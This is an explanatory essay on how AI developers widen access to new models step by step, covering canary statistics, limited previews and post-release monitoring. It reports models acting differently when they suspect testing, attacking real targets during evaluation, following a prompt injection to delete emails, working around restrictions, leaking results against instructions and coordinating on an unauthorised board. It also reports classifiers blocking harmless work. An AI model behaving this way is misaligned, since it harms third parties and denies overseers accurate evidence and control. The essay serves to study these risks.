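A model may behave well only while it thinks it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports some evidence of this from a quick experiment, which peralice called very tentative. Each model got a task designed to tempt it to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

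OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work, and found that all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's real purpose or a false one shifted the scores substantially, in opposite directions. A model that misunderstands a test's purpose may therefore fail for reasons that have little to do with real use.

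A model that suspects it is being tested can also become more dangerous. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

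The effect can go either way, so a developer cannot correct for it with a standard safety margin and has to measure it for each model. cheema (2026) complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic had not done this properly. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but gave little indication of how the model's behaviour changed. Apollo Research saw so much awareness of testing in Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to Anthropic's documentation, which Ivanov quotes in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

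Replaying real conversations helps testers detect everyday misbehaviour. But few ordinary users ask a chatbot to attack a computer network, so testers still have to invent scenarios for the most serious dangers, and models recognise invented scenarios as tests more easily than real conversations.

### What experts find by looking for it

Experts can find rare failures with fewer tests by choosing situations in which failure is likely. Suppose a fault occurs in one message in ten million overall, but in one in five hacking exercises of a certain kind. A tester who knows this needs 14 of those exercises for a 95% chance of seeing the fault, whereas random sampling would take about 30 million messages.

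Mythos 5 failed at about that rate in AISI's tests. The same behaviour would probably never have appeared in ordinary use, because few users set such exercises and Anthropic's general releases have the safeguards that AISI had switched off. Testing without safeguards shows what a model might do for someone who got past them. It can also be dangerous, and AISI no longer enables internet access by default in these tests.

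Experts can also measure how much work an attack takes. According to the UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's testers once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. With the next generation of models they needed several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase. Counting failures in ordinary conversations would not measure this. The failure rate in ordinary use is also a poor guide to the risk from deliberate attackers, because one person can spend a week finding a jailbreak and then publish it, and a failure that almost never happened by accident can quickly become common.

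Expert testing can show that a fault exists, but it gives much less information about how often users will encounter it. Jones and colleagues point out that a deliberate search can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss others by looking in the wrong place. Williams and colleagues suggest testing risky conversations far more heavily than their share of real traffic, then correcting for this when estimating the overall failure rate. If risky conversations make up one in 10,000 and the model fails in one in 1,000 of those, the overall rate is one in ten million. By the rule of three, about 3,000 risky conversations without a failure would be enough to rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000 in such conversations.

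Testers need far fewer samples if they concentrate on risky conversations, but they have to know which conversations are risky. OpenAI's testers, for example, would not have thought to take extra samples of GPT-3's advertisements for dubious medicines.

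## Widening access step by step

In a staged rollout, the developer samples real use, so it does not have to guess in advance which conversations are risky. It still has to decide what to count, how many people to expose and which result would make it stop. Internet companies have largely automated these decisions.

### The rollout as an algorithm

The routine goes roughly like this:

1. Pick the canary at random from the people who will eventually get the new version, and pick a control group of the same size that keeps the old one.
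2. Write down what to measure, how big a difference would matter, and how strong the evidence must be to raise an alarm.
3. Switch the canary to the new version and compare the two groups over the same hours.
4. If the alarm goes off, roll back. If it stays silent but there are too few data to rule out a difference that matters, hold. Otherwise widen to a larger group and return to step 3.

*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a version of this for the ride-hailing company Uber. In its example, the new version reaches 1% of users on the first day, then 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% on the following days. The control group grows along with the group receiving the new version until the last step, when nobody remains on the old version and the comparison ends.

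Developers need a control group because use changes from day to day. Without one, they might blame the new version for a rise in complaints on Monday that was caused by the start of the working week. They also need to choose the first users at random, since the trusted customers AI developers often let in first may use a model quite differently from everyone else.

The developer also has to look at the canary's figures separately. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers, gives the example of a faulty version that fails on 20% of requests. If it receives 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. That limits the damage, but someone watching only the overall failure rate could easily miss such a small rise. Google suggests using perhaps a dozen measures at most, starting with those that most clearly reflect problems for users.

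If no alarm goes off, that may only mean that the sample is too small, as Zhao and colleagues warn, so a rollout needs a separate rule for when to widen access. They tried three rules. The first follows a fixed timetable, and the second exposes just enough users to detect a difference of a chosen size. The third sets a limit on harm, such as 1,000 users who lose a trip, and widens access as fast as it can while keeping the chance of exceeding that limit near 10%.

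To compare the rules, the researchers took real Uber data and artificially shifted one measure by about 5% in the canary. Every rule detected the shift in at least 97% of trials. The harm budget rule was fastest, at 44 hours on average, compared with 58 for a slow timetable. A timetable that jumped from 1% to 10% exceeded the harm budget in 22% of trials, compared with 12% for both the slow timetable and the budget rule. In *Balancing Risk and Reward*, Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023) also calculate the size of each stage from a fixed budget that the rollout is unlikely to use up.

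Allowing up to 1,000 lost taxi trips is easy to defend, but it is much harder to name an acceptable number of people whom a chatbot may talk into harming themselves. A developer that refuses to name a number still accepts some risk of such harm, and how much depends partly on the size of its release stages.

### Why repeated looks need a sequential test

A developer running a canary wants to check the results every hour or more often, but ordinary statistical tests do not allow for repeated checks. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if the developer checks once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Even when two versions are equally good, the measured difference between them fluctuates by chance, so each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm.

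*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), a paper on survey experiments, reports results from 1,000 simulated surveys with no real effect. A conventional test applied after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th, raised a false alarm in about 35% of them. The rate can reach 100% if the test is repeated indefinitely, according to *Always Valid Inference* (2015), which adapted sequential tests to online experiments.

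A sequential test stays reliable however often the developer checks the results. One kind tracks the fortune of an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the two versions differ, at odds that would be fair if they were the same. The developer recalculates the fortune from the canary's data after every use and raises the alarm if it reaches $20. If the versions are the same, no betting strategy can raise the gambler's expected fortune above $1. The chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, since with any higher chance, a gambler who stopped at $20 would have an expected fortune of more than $1. In the simulated surveys, the false-alarm rate of a test of this kind stayed below 5%.

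A sequential test requires stronger evidence at any one moment than a conventional test does. In a re-analysis of a real experiment with 18,021 respondents, the conventional method detected 24 of 27 possible effects and the sequential one detected 20. Developers accept this drawback because they can stop a bad release early. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, reported that a sequential test at Netflix took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing and 65 seconds to detect a fault that made them start late. The company's earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more.

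Lindon and colleagues also compare the whole range of results, because an unchanged average can hide much longer delays for a few people with poor connections. A chatbot could likewise please its average user while a few are seriously harmed. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) provides sequential tests for counts of events such as errors, which suit reports of harm better than averages do.

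Netflix gets its answers in seconds because people press play so often, but detecting rare harms takes far more data. Suppose a harm doubles from a low rate *p*, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the increase with a 5% false-alarm rate. The sample-size formula of Zhao and colleagues then gives about 38/*p* uses in each group. If the harm rises from 1 to 2 in 100,000 uses, each group needs 3.8 million uses, or 76 million if the developer hears about only 5% of cases.

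### A simple model of the harm

If the harm is a theft or a suicide, a responsible developer would act after a handful of confirmed cases rather than wait for a statistically significant difference between two groups. A simple mathematical model with invented numbers illustrates roughly how much harm happens before the developer acts.

Let *p* be the chance that one use causes a harmful incident, *N* the number of uses a day and *q* the chance that the developer recognises such an incident. The developer acts after *m* recognised incidents. A further *R* days pass before the harm stops, because reporting and responding both take time.

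If the developer recognises a fraction *q* of incidents, it takes 1/*q* incidents on average to produce one recognised case, and *m*/*q* to produce *m* of them. The size of the stage does not enter into this. During the lag, *N* × *p* incidents occur each day for *R* days. The expected total is therefore

*m*/*q* + *N* × *p* × *R*

Take *m* = 3, *q* = 5%, *p* = 1 in 100,000 and *R* = 3 days.

| Uses a day | Time until the third recognisable incident | Incidents up to then | Incidents during the lag | Total |
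|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 60 days | 60 | 3 | 63 |
| 1 million | 6 days | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| 1 billion | 9 minutes | 60 | 30,000 | 30,060 |

A small stage and a full release both produce 60 incidents before detection, but the small stage takes longer to produce them. The small stage prevents incidents only during the lag, when it produces 30 more and a full release produces 30,000 more.

A canary can therefore be too small. The two parts of the sum are equal at 2 million uses a day, and well below that size the developer gains little by shrinking the stage further. Going from a million uses a day to 100,000 avoids 27 incidents but delays the third recognised incident by 54 days. The developer would do better to recognise a larger share of incidents. If *q* were 20%, only 15 incidents would occur before the third recognised one, whatever the size of the stage.

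The model assumes that every use carries the same risk at every stage, that incidents are independent, and that the developer receives no false reports. It also assumes that the stage does not widen during the lag and that a rollback ends the harm completely. The figure of 60 is an average, and more than 120 incidents would occur before the third recognisable one about 6% of the time. The model counts all incidents equally, so it is a poor guide to harms where even one case is too many.

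### Claude in Chrome

Anthropic's extension for Google's Chrome browser is a well-documented case of widening access to an AI product. It lets Claude read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms using the user's logins. The main danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the model follows them. This may produce only misleading text from an ordinary chatbot, but Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that the same attack on a model with tools can leak data or cause irreversible actions.

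The pilot began on 26 August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025). Before the launch, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports that 23.6% of attacks succeeded without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, Claude deleted the user's emails without asking because an email disguised as a security notice told it to. Against a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, such as form fields invisible to humans, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

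Anthropic therefore let people use a product that had failed against about one in nine attacks in the company's own tests. As precautions, Claude asked permission before high-risk actions such as purchases and could not open financial sites, and Anthropic gave it to volunteers whose work was not safety-critical. Anthropic argued that internal tests could not reproduce the variety of real browsing. Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, credited the company with devoting most of its announcement to the security risks, but had written two days earlier that the whole idea of such an extension was probably "fatally flawed".

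| Date | Who had access | Attacks that succeeded with safeguards | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 11.2% | 123 fixed cases |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | 1.4% (Opus 4.5) | An automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment |
| 2026, general availability | Every paid plan | 0% (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), 0.3% (Fable 5) | Stronger attacks from professional testers |

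These percentages are not directly comparable, because the tests changed. In November 2025 Anthropic warned that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk, and the later test supports this warning. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that 16.7% of the newer attacks that reached Opus 4.5 succeeded, even with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025. Some settings had also changed, but it looks as though the 1.4% reflected the attacks Anthropic knew about at the time, and a skilled attacker could have succeeded much more often.

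Even so, the defences improved. On the same newer test, only 3.8% of attacks succeeded against Opus 5 without extra safeguards, and the few that succeeded against Fable 5 with safeguards were of low severity. The Decoder reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, 129 random trials without a failure would still allow a failure rate of up to 2.3%, and attackers do not choose their methods at random. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts.

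The first users' contribution is less clear. Anthropic collects new attacks from its own automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use, and trains later models on them. But its announcements give no count of attacks on pilot users, or of attacks that the pilot revealed first. All the percentages come from attacks that Anthropic or its testers staged. As with GPT-2, a slow release gave the developer time for more testing.

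The product also changed as its audience grew. In August 2026 Anthropic added Cowork, its assistant for work tasks, to the extension, according to TechRadar's *Claude Cowork is coming to your Chrome browser*. At general availability, Claude could act without the user approving each step, while a classifier checked each action against the original request. A pilot in which people approve the risky steps provides weaker evidence about a product that leaves those approvals to software. Outside researchers also warned of a flaw other than prompt injection that remained open after they had alerted Anthropic several times, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in July 2026 in *Claude’s AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions*.

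### Where stages fail

Canaries help with ordinary software. The navigation app Waze estimates that they can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that users notice, according to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*. AI models are a harder case. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that research on canaries concerns software judged by engagement or system performance, and that few researchers have formally studied how the method transfers to models whose input data keep changing.

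Some harms are too rare for a canary release to detect. In its published advice on rollouts, Spotify expects a 1% stage to reveal a large change, such as a fivefold rise in crashes, but not a subtle one. If 1,000 pilot users each used a product ten times a day, a harm that occurs once in 100,000 uses would occur about once every ten days. With the other numbers from the model above, the third recognisable case would take 600 days to appear, so a lack of reports from a pilot of that size is almost no evidence about such a harm.

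Other harms build up too slowly for a short stage to catch. Spotify's first stage lasts from a few hours to a day, whereas a person may take months to become dependent on a chatbot. OpenAI had to withdraw a 2025 update to GPT-4o that had passed its trials with users. Google advises running a canary for at least as long as one complete task takes, which may be days for an AI agent. To catch slower effects, a developer can keep a small control group on the old version for months, but it must then run two models, and the control group misses any improvements.

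Attackers may wait for the full release. Someone who hides instructions in a web page profits only when a victim's browser agent reads them, and a canary release to 1,000 users scattered across the internet offers few victims. An attacker who finds a flaw early has good reason to save it until millions of people have the product. A lack of attacks during the canary release is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards will hold, and the developer has to pay testers to attack the product before criminals find it worthwhile.

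Comparing users can also miss harm to other people. If a person in the canary uses the new model to write a convincing scam, the victim may be in the control group or may never have used the product. If the victim's complaint reaches the developer, it does not show which version wrote the message. Google describes a milder form of this problem in software, where a bad canary can slow down the systems it shares with the control group. Both groups then get worse, and the difference between them shrinks.

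Finally, stages limit harm less when they are shorter than the reporting lag. Suppose a service will have a billion uses a day at full release and follows Uber's example timetable, with one day per stage. At 1% it has 10 million uses and, with *p* at 1 in 100,000, about 100 incidents on the first day. The third recognisable one occurs after about 14 hours. But if the lag is three days, the rollout has reached 50% of users by the time the harm stops, and about 5,600 incidents have occurred. If the developer had stayed at 1% until the reports came in, there would have been about 360. Releasing to everyone at once would have caused about 30,000, so even hurried stages are better than none, as the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 showed for ordinary software.

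## Limited previews and vetted first users

A developer whose model can break into computers has good reason to release it first to users it trusts. Several of the strongest models of 2026 first reached outsiders this way, through a limited preview. Uber and Netflix can choose the first users of a new version at random, because hardly anyone could hurt people with a taxi or video app.

### Choosing users by trust

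Suppose one person in 10,000 would use a new model for crime, and the model will eventually have 100 million users. A canary release to a random 1% of those users would include about 100 criminals, while a preview for 50 vetted companies might include none. The preview would then avoid the harm those criminals could do, but the developer would not learn how well its safeguards work against the 10,000 criminals in the full release.

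A preview can also give defenders a head start. Security teams that get the model first can find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers can search for them with an equally good tool. The head start ends when attackers get such a tool from anyone, including a rival developer, and it protects only machines that have received the fixes.

A preview limited to vetted users is a poor way to find faults that depend on who is using the model. A developer will not learn how a chatbot responds to a lonely teenager from a bank's security engineers. Such a preview is better at finding faults that any user might run into, such as the model failing to follow an instruction halfway through a long task. Vetted security professionals may even reveal more than a random group would about filters that block honest work, because their requests often look like an attacker's.

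| Model | Preview or release began | First users | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 11 launch partners and over 40 other organisations | About 150 more organisations from 2 June |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Everyone (Fable), existing preview partners (Mythos) | Both switched off from 12 June, Fable back on 1 July |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | About 20 companies with US government approval | General release on 9 July |
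| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Some cybersecurity customers | Other paying customers, except those on the cheapest plan |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | A restricted group | Withheld from the public for the time being |

### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

The launch partners for Mythos Preview included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The other participants build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use and said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

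By early June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new members came from more than 15 countries and industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

The number of flaws found overstates the head start, because people still had to check, disclose and patch them. Anthropic wrote that this work had become the bottleneck. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working attack on a publicly known flaw in Windows. Anyone slow to install a patch would have little protection against an attacker with a similar model.

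Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI took less time on at least one measure. On 26 June, 80 days after the Mythos preview began, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that its new model was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. OpenAI put safeguards around that model, but a developer that released an equally skilled one without them could have ended the defenders' head start at that point.

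On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect likely misuse. When the classifiers flagged a request about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic gave the preview's partners Claude Mythos 5, which had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

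The main change between the preview and the public release was therefore in the safeguards. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before launch. Outsiders offered rewards for finding a universal jailbreak found none in over 1,000 hours, though AISI made progress towards one in a brief first test. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for general access and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later it judged its own safeguards strong enough. The last test results may have arrived that week, but Anthropic did not explain in either announcement why its assessment had changed.

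The preview partners could do little to test the classifiers, because they had been given the model to do the work that the classifiers block. In April, Anthropic had planned to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model. This is sensible because ordinary users can then test a filter without getting access to the more dangerous model it is meant for.

Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to be cautious. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average but blocked a lot of harmless work, and developers complained. Anthropic loosened them at the start of September, cutting interventions by 85% on medical and biological questions and by roughly 60% per session for some users' cybersecurity work, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A preview limited to security teams would have revealed few of the cases where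 the classifiers blocked harmless biology questions.

### GPT-5.6, Astra and Argon

GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in preview. The US government asked for the restriction and approved the participants, about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI used the time partly to find out whether legitimate users could still do their normal work with the new safeguards in place. A group of 20 companies can show this only roughly. Even if 20 randomly chosen companies had no trouble, one could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of all companies would have trouble, and these 20 were not a random sample.

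Much of the evidence about deliberate attacks came from testers. OpenAI ran automated attacks against its own safeguards, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips, a standard AI processor, and outside experts kept attacking the safeguards during the preview. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Department of Commerce testing body, ran further tests before the general release on 9 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

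OpenAI moved more slowly with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it determined that the model might be at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and it kept many experiments with Astra on hold until they met stricter security rules. The release began on 3 September with some cybersecurity customers. Other paying customers were to follow, but eNCA's *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that users on the free tier and the cheapest paid plan would get no access. Altman told those waiting, "I know it is frustrating and I appreciate the patience."

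Altman justified releasing Astra despite the remaining uncertainty by arguing that cyberattacks were about to change completely, and that society could defend itself only by using such tools quickly. This is a good argument for serving defenders first, but it doesn't explain why subscribers to a more expensive plan should get access before subscribers to the cheapest one, since paying more doesn't show good intentions. OpenAI may have been short of computing power, and outsiders can easily mistake a capacity limit for a safety measure. Anthropic cited a shortage of computing power in June as its reason for limiting how long subscription plans would include Fable 5.

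Google announced on 30 September that it was restricting access to Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). By then, all three leading developers had limited the first release of a top model within a six-month period.

### The long-running model inside OpenAI

A developer knows its own staff better than any other users, and OpenAI's best evidence for limited release comes from its staff's use of the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture. The model could work on one problem for very long periods without help. OpenAI allowed limited internal use and monitored it.

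Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get around it. Sometimes each step looked acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI's tests had missed these failures, and safety controls that checked one action at a time were poorly suited to catching them.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and gave users a clearer view of what the model had done. A new monitor followed each session from start to finish and could pause it and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and several weeks later, on 20 July, reported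 no serious circumvention since.

This small release clearly worked as defenders of the approach promise. The evidence is still useful even though the users were chosen by trust, because the failures came from the model's persistence and not from anyone's bad intentions. The replay is less convincing, since OpenAI had designed the safeguards around failures like these, and a monitor that catches known kinds of misbehaviour may still miss new ones.

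OpenAI could not fully undo one of the failures. During an internal evaluation on a public benchmark, the model posted its results on a public website, although it had been told to report them only inside the company. OpenAI quickly took the submission down, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record entries cited it, including one from a rival's model, Claude Opus 4.7. The results concerned a faster way to train a small language model, so the reuse did no obvious harm. Taking the post down would have been just as ineffective if it had contained private data.

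### Harm before any release

The Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's own tests and involved no outside users. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a coordinated attack lasting several days, which AI agents organised on an unauthorised shared message board. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) put the number of agents involved between 7 and 13 July at about 1,200.

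Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. OpenAI could redact their report, but METR said the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. Outsiders therefore know more about this failure than about most failures in limited previews, where usually only the developer describes what went wrong.

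Hugging Face had not signed up for a preview of these models. In late August, Alabama opened an investigation into OpenAI over the attack, eNCA reported. A staged release limits how many people can use a model, but the danger during an evaluation depends on how many agents the developer runs and what their computers can reach. A developer can run many agents with broad access before the model has any customers.

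OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged a gap in the company's earlier monitoring. OpenAI had focused on internal use of its frontier models and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. It seems to have watched its long-running model more closely than it watched some of its tests.

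After the break-in, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using tools with internet access on its research computers until it had built safer arrangements. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It now requires monitoring of all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a sign of trouble. If the alert indicates a possible critical breach and staff cannot rule one out within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. An attack like July's, which lasted for days, would leave plenty of time for this if the system detected the early signs. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

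Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warned that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Developers should therefore treat a dangerous evaluation as a stage of release and decide beforehand what would make them stop it.

### Who gets in, and who decides

Most of the launch partners for Mythos Preview were large American companies, which could repair their products before smaller rivals had the same help. Anthropic argues that billions of people depend on these companies' systems, so a flaw fixed at Apple or Microsoft also protects people who have never heard of the preview. This is a good reason to start with such companies but a weak reason to limit access to them. Anthropic itself wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably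 need the most advanced tools. By then it had admitted about 200 organisations, or at most one for every thousand that it expected to need them. OpenAI similarly objected that its own GPT-5.6 preview kept the best tools from defenders and from partners abroad.

The US government's role in these decisions was not always clear. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" to GPT-5.6, according to a report in The Information cited in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted", and pointed out that an executive order of 2 June bars mandatory licensing. OpenAI was therefore formally free to refuse, although it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

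On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The cause turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

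Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that much weaker models could reproduce that demonstration. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless programming work. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic is not a neutral source, but if its comparison is right, the 18-day suspension improved safety very little.

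Government involvement still has some merit, since a developer with a product to sell should not be the only judge of whether it is safe. CAISI gave a second opinion by testing both companies' models. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Such a process would also help companies outside a preview find out what they have to do to get in.

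### Leaks and previews without an end

A vetted list restricts access reliably only if everyone who gets access through it is reliable. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group still had access when the story appeared two weeks later. The group had apparently not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

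Leaks become more likely as more organisations join a preview. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, with 50 organisations, and about 87% with 200. Because Mythos is a hosted model, Anthropic can cut off an intruder once it notices one, but the intruder keeps whatever the model has already produced.

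A preview that starts as an emergency measure can also become permanent. Axios reported in June that Anthropic had no clear timeline for opening Mythos 5 to more vetted users. In October Anthropic launched an expanded programme with three levels of access for security professionals, and moved the existing Glasswing members into it.

Such a system may well be right for skills that help both attackers and defenders. But people left out of a short preview only have to wait, while those left out of a permanent one never get the capability, so they have a stronger claim to know the criteria and to challenge a refusal. In 2019 Zhang would have accepted a delay for GPT-2 if it had a fixed end date. OpenAI came close to setting such a date for GPT-5.6, which it promised to release broadly within weeks. A developer that cannot set a date can at least set a condition, as Anthropic did in April when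 it tied wider access to better safeguards.

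## Noticing problems after release

A developer can act on a problem only once it knows about it. The detection delay is the time from the first harm to when the developer recognizes the problem. In that time, a person or program has to notice the harm, and the developer has to hear about it and connect it to the model.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press among the ways the company may learn of an incident. Outside researchers and courts belong on the list too. The delays below are approximate.

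| Channel | What it can show | Usual delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated classifiers | Known kinds of misuse | Seconds | New kinds of harm, and requests that look innocent one at a time |
| Aggregate analysis | Patterns across many conversations | Hours or days | Rare events |
| User reports | Faults that annoy users | Days or weeks | Harm that users don't notice or don't mind |
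| Outside researchers | Flaws they set out to find | Weeks or months | Anything they have no access to |
| Journalists | Striking cases and leaks | Weeks or months | Dull harms, and how common a harm is |
| Courts | One case in great detail | Months or years | Victims who cannot sue or don't know that AI was involved |

Classifiers are fast because they check messages as they arrive, but the developer still has to work out which flags point to real problems. Suppose a service handles a billion messages a day and one in 100,000 is harmful. Its classifier catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will then flag 9,000 harmful messages and about a million harmless ones every day, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. At a minute per flag, checking them all would take about 2,100 people working eight-hour days. The developer has to leave most flags to software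 or find a way to review many conversations at once.

### Clio

Anthropic built a system for this called Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it finds patterns in conversations that no employee has read:

1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
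3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the summaries into *k* groups, often thousands. It picks *k* centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
4. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and a further check removes any description that contains private information.
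5. A model arranges the groups into broader categories, which analysts explore on a map.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. To measure its accuracy, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for guessing. On a second set covering 18 worrying topics, such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy was 84%. The researchers attribute part of the drop to overlapping topics and to Claude's reluctance to write such conversations. They also checked 200 real conversations by hand and found 96% of the summaries accurate.

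These are good results for sorting common topics, but they are weak evidence about the chance of noticing a new harm, because each topic in the first test made up about a twentieth of the data. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

Clio is much better at finding misuse spread over many accounts. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same subject. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a classifier checking them one by one would have flagged nothing. Anthropic investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and removed them. After its October 2024 release of a model that could operate a computer, Anthropic also ran Clio because it did not expect its testers to have thought of everything.

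Anthropic also used Clio to find errors in its classifiers. They flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group of unrestricted role-plays on sensitive themes, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They also wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a monster does. Claude did not necessarily give a harmful answer in the conversations the classifiers missed, since it may have refused.

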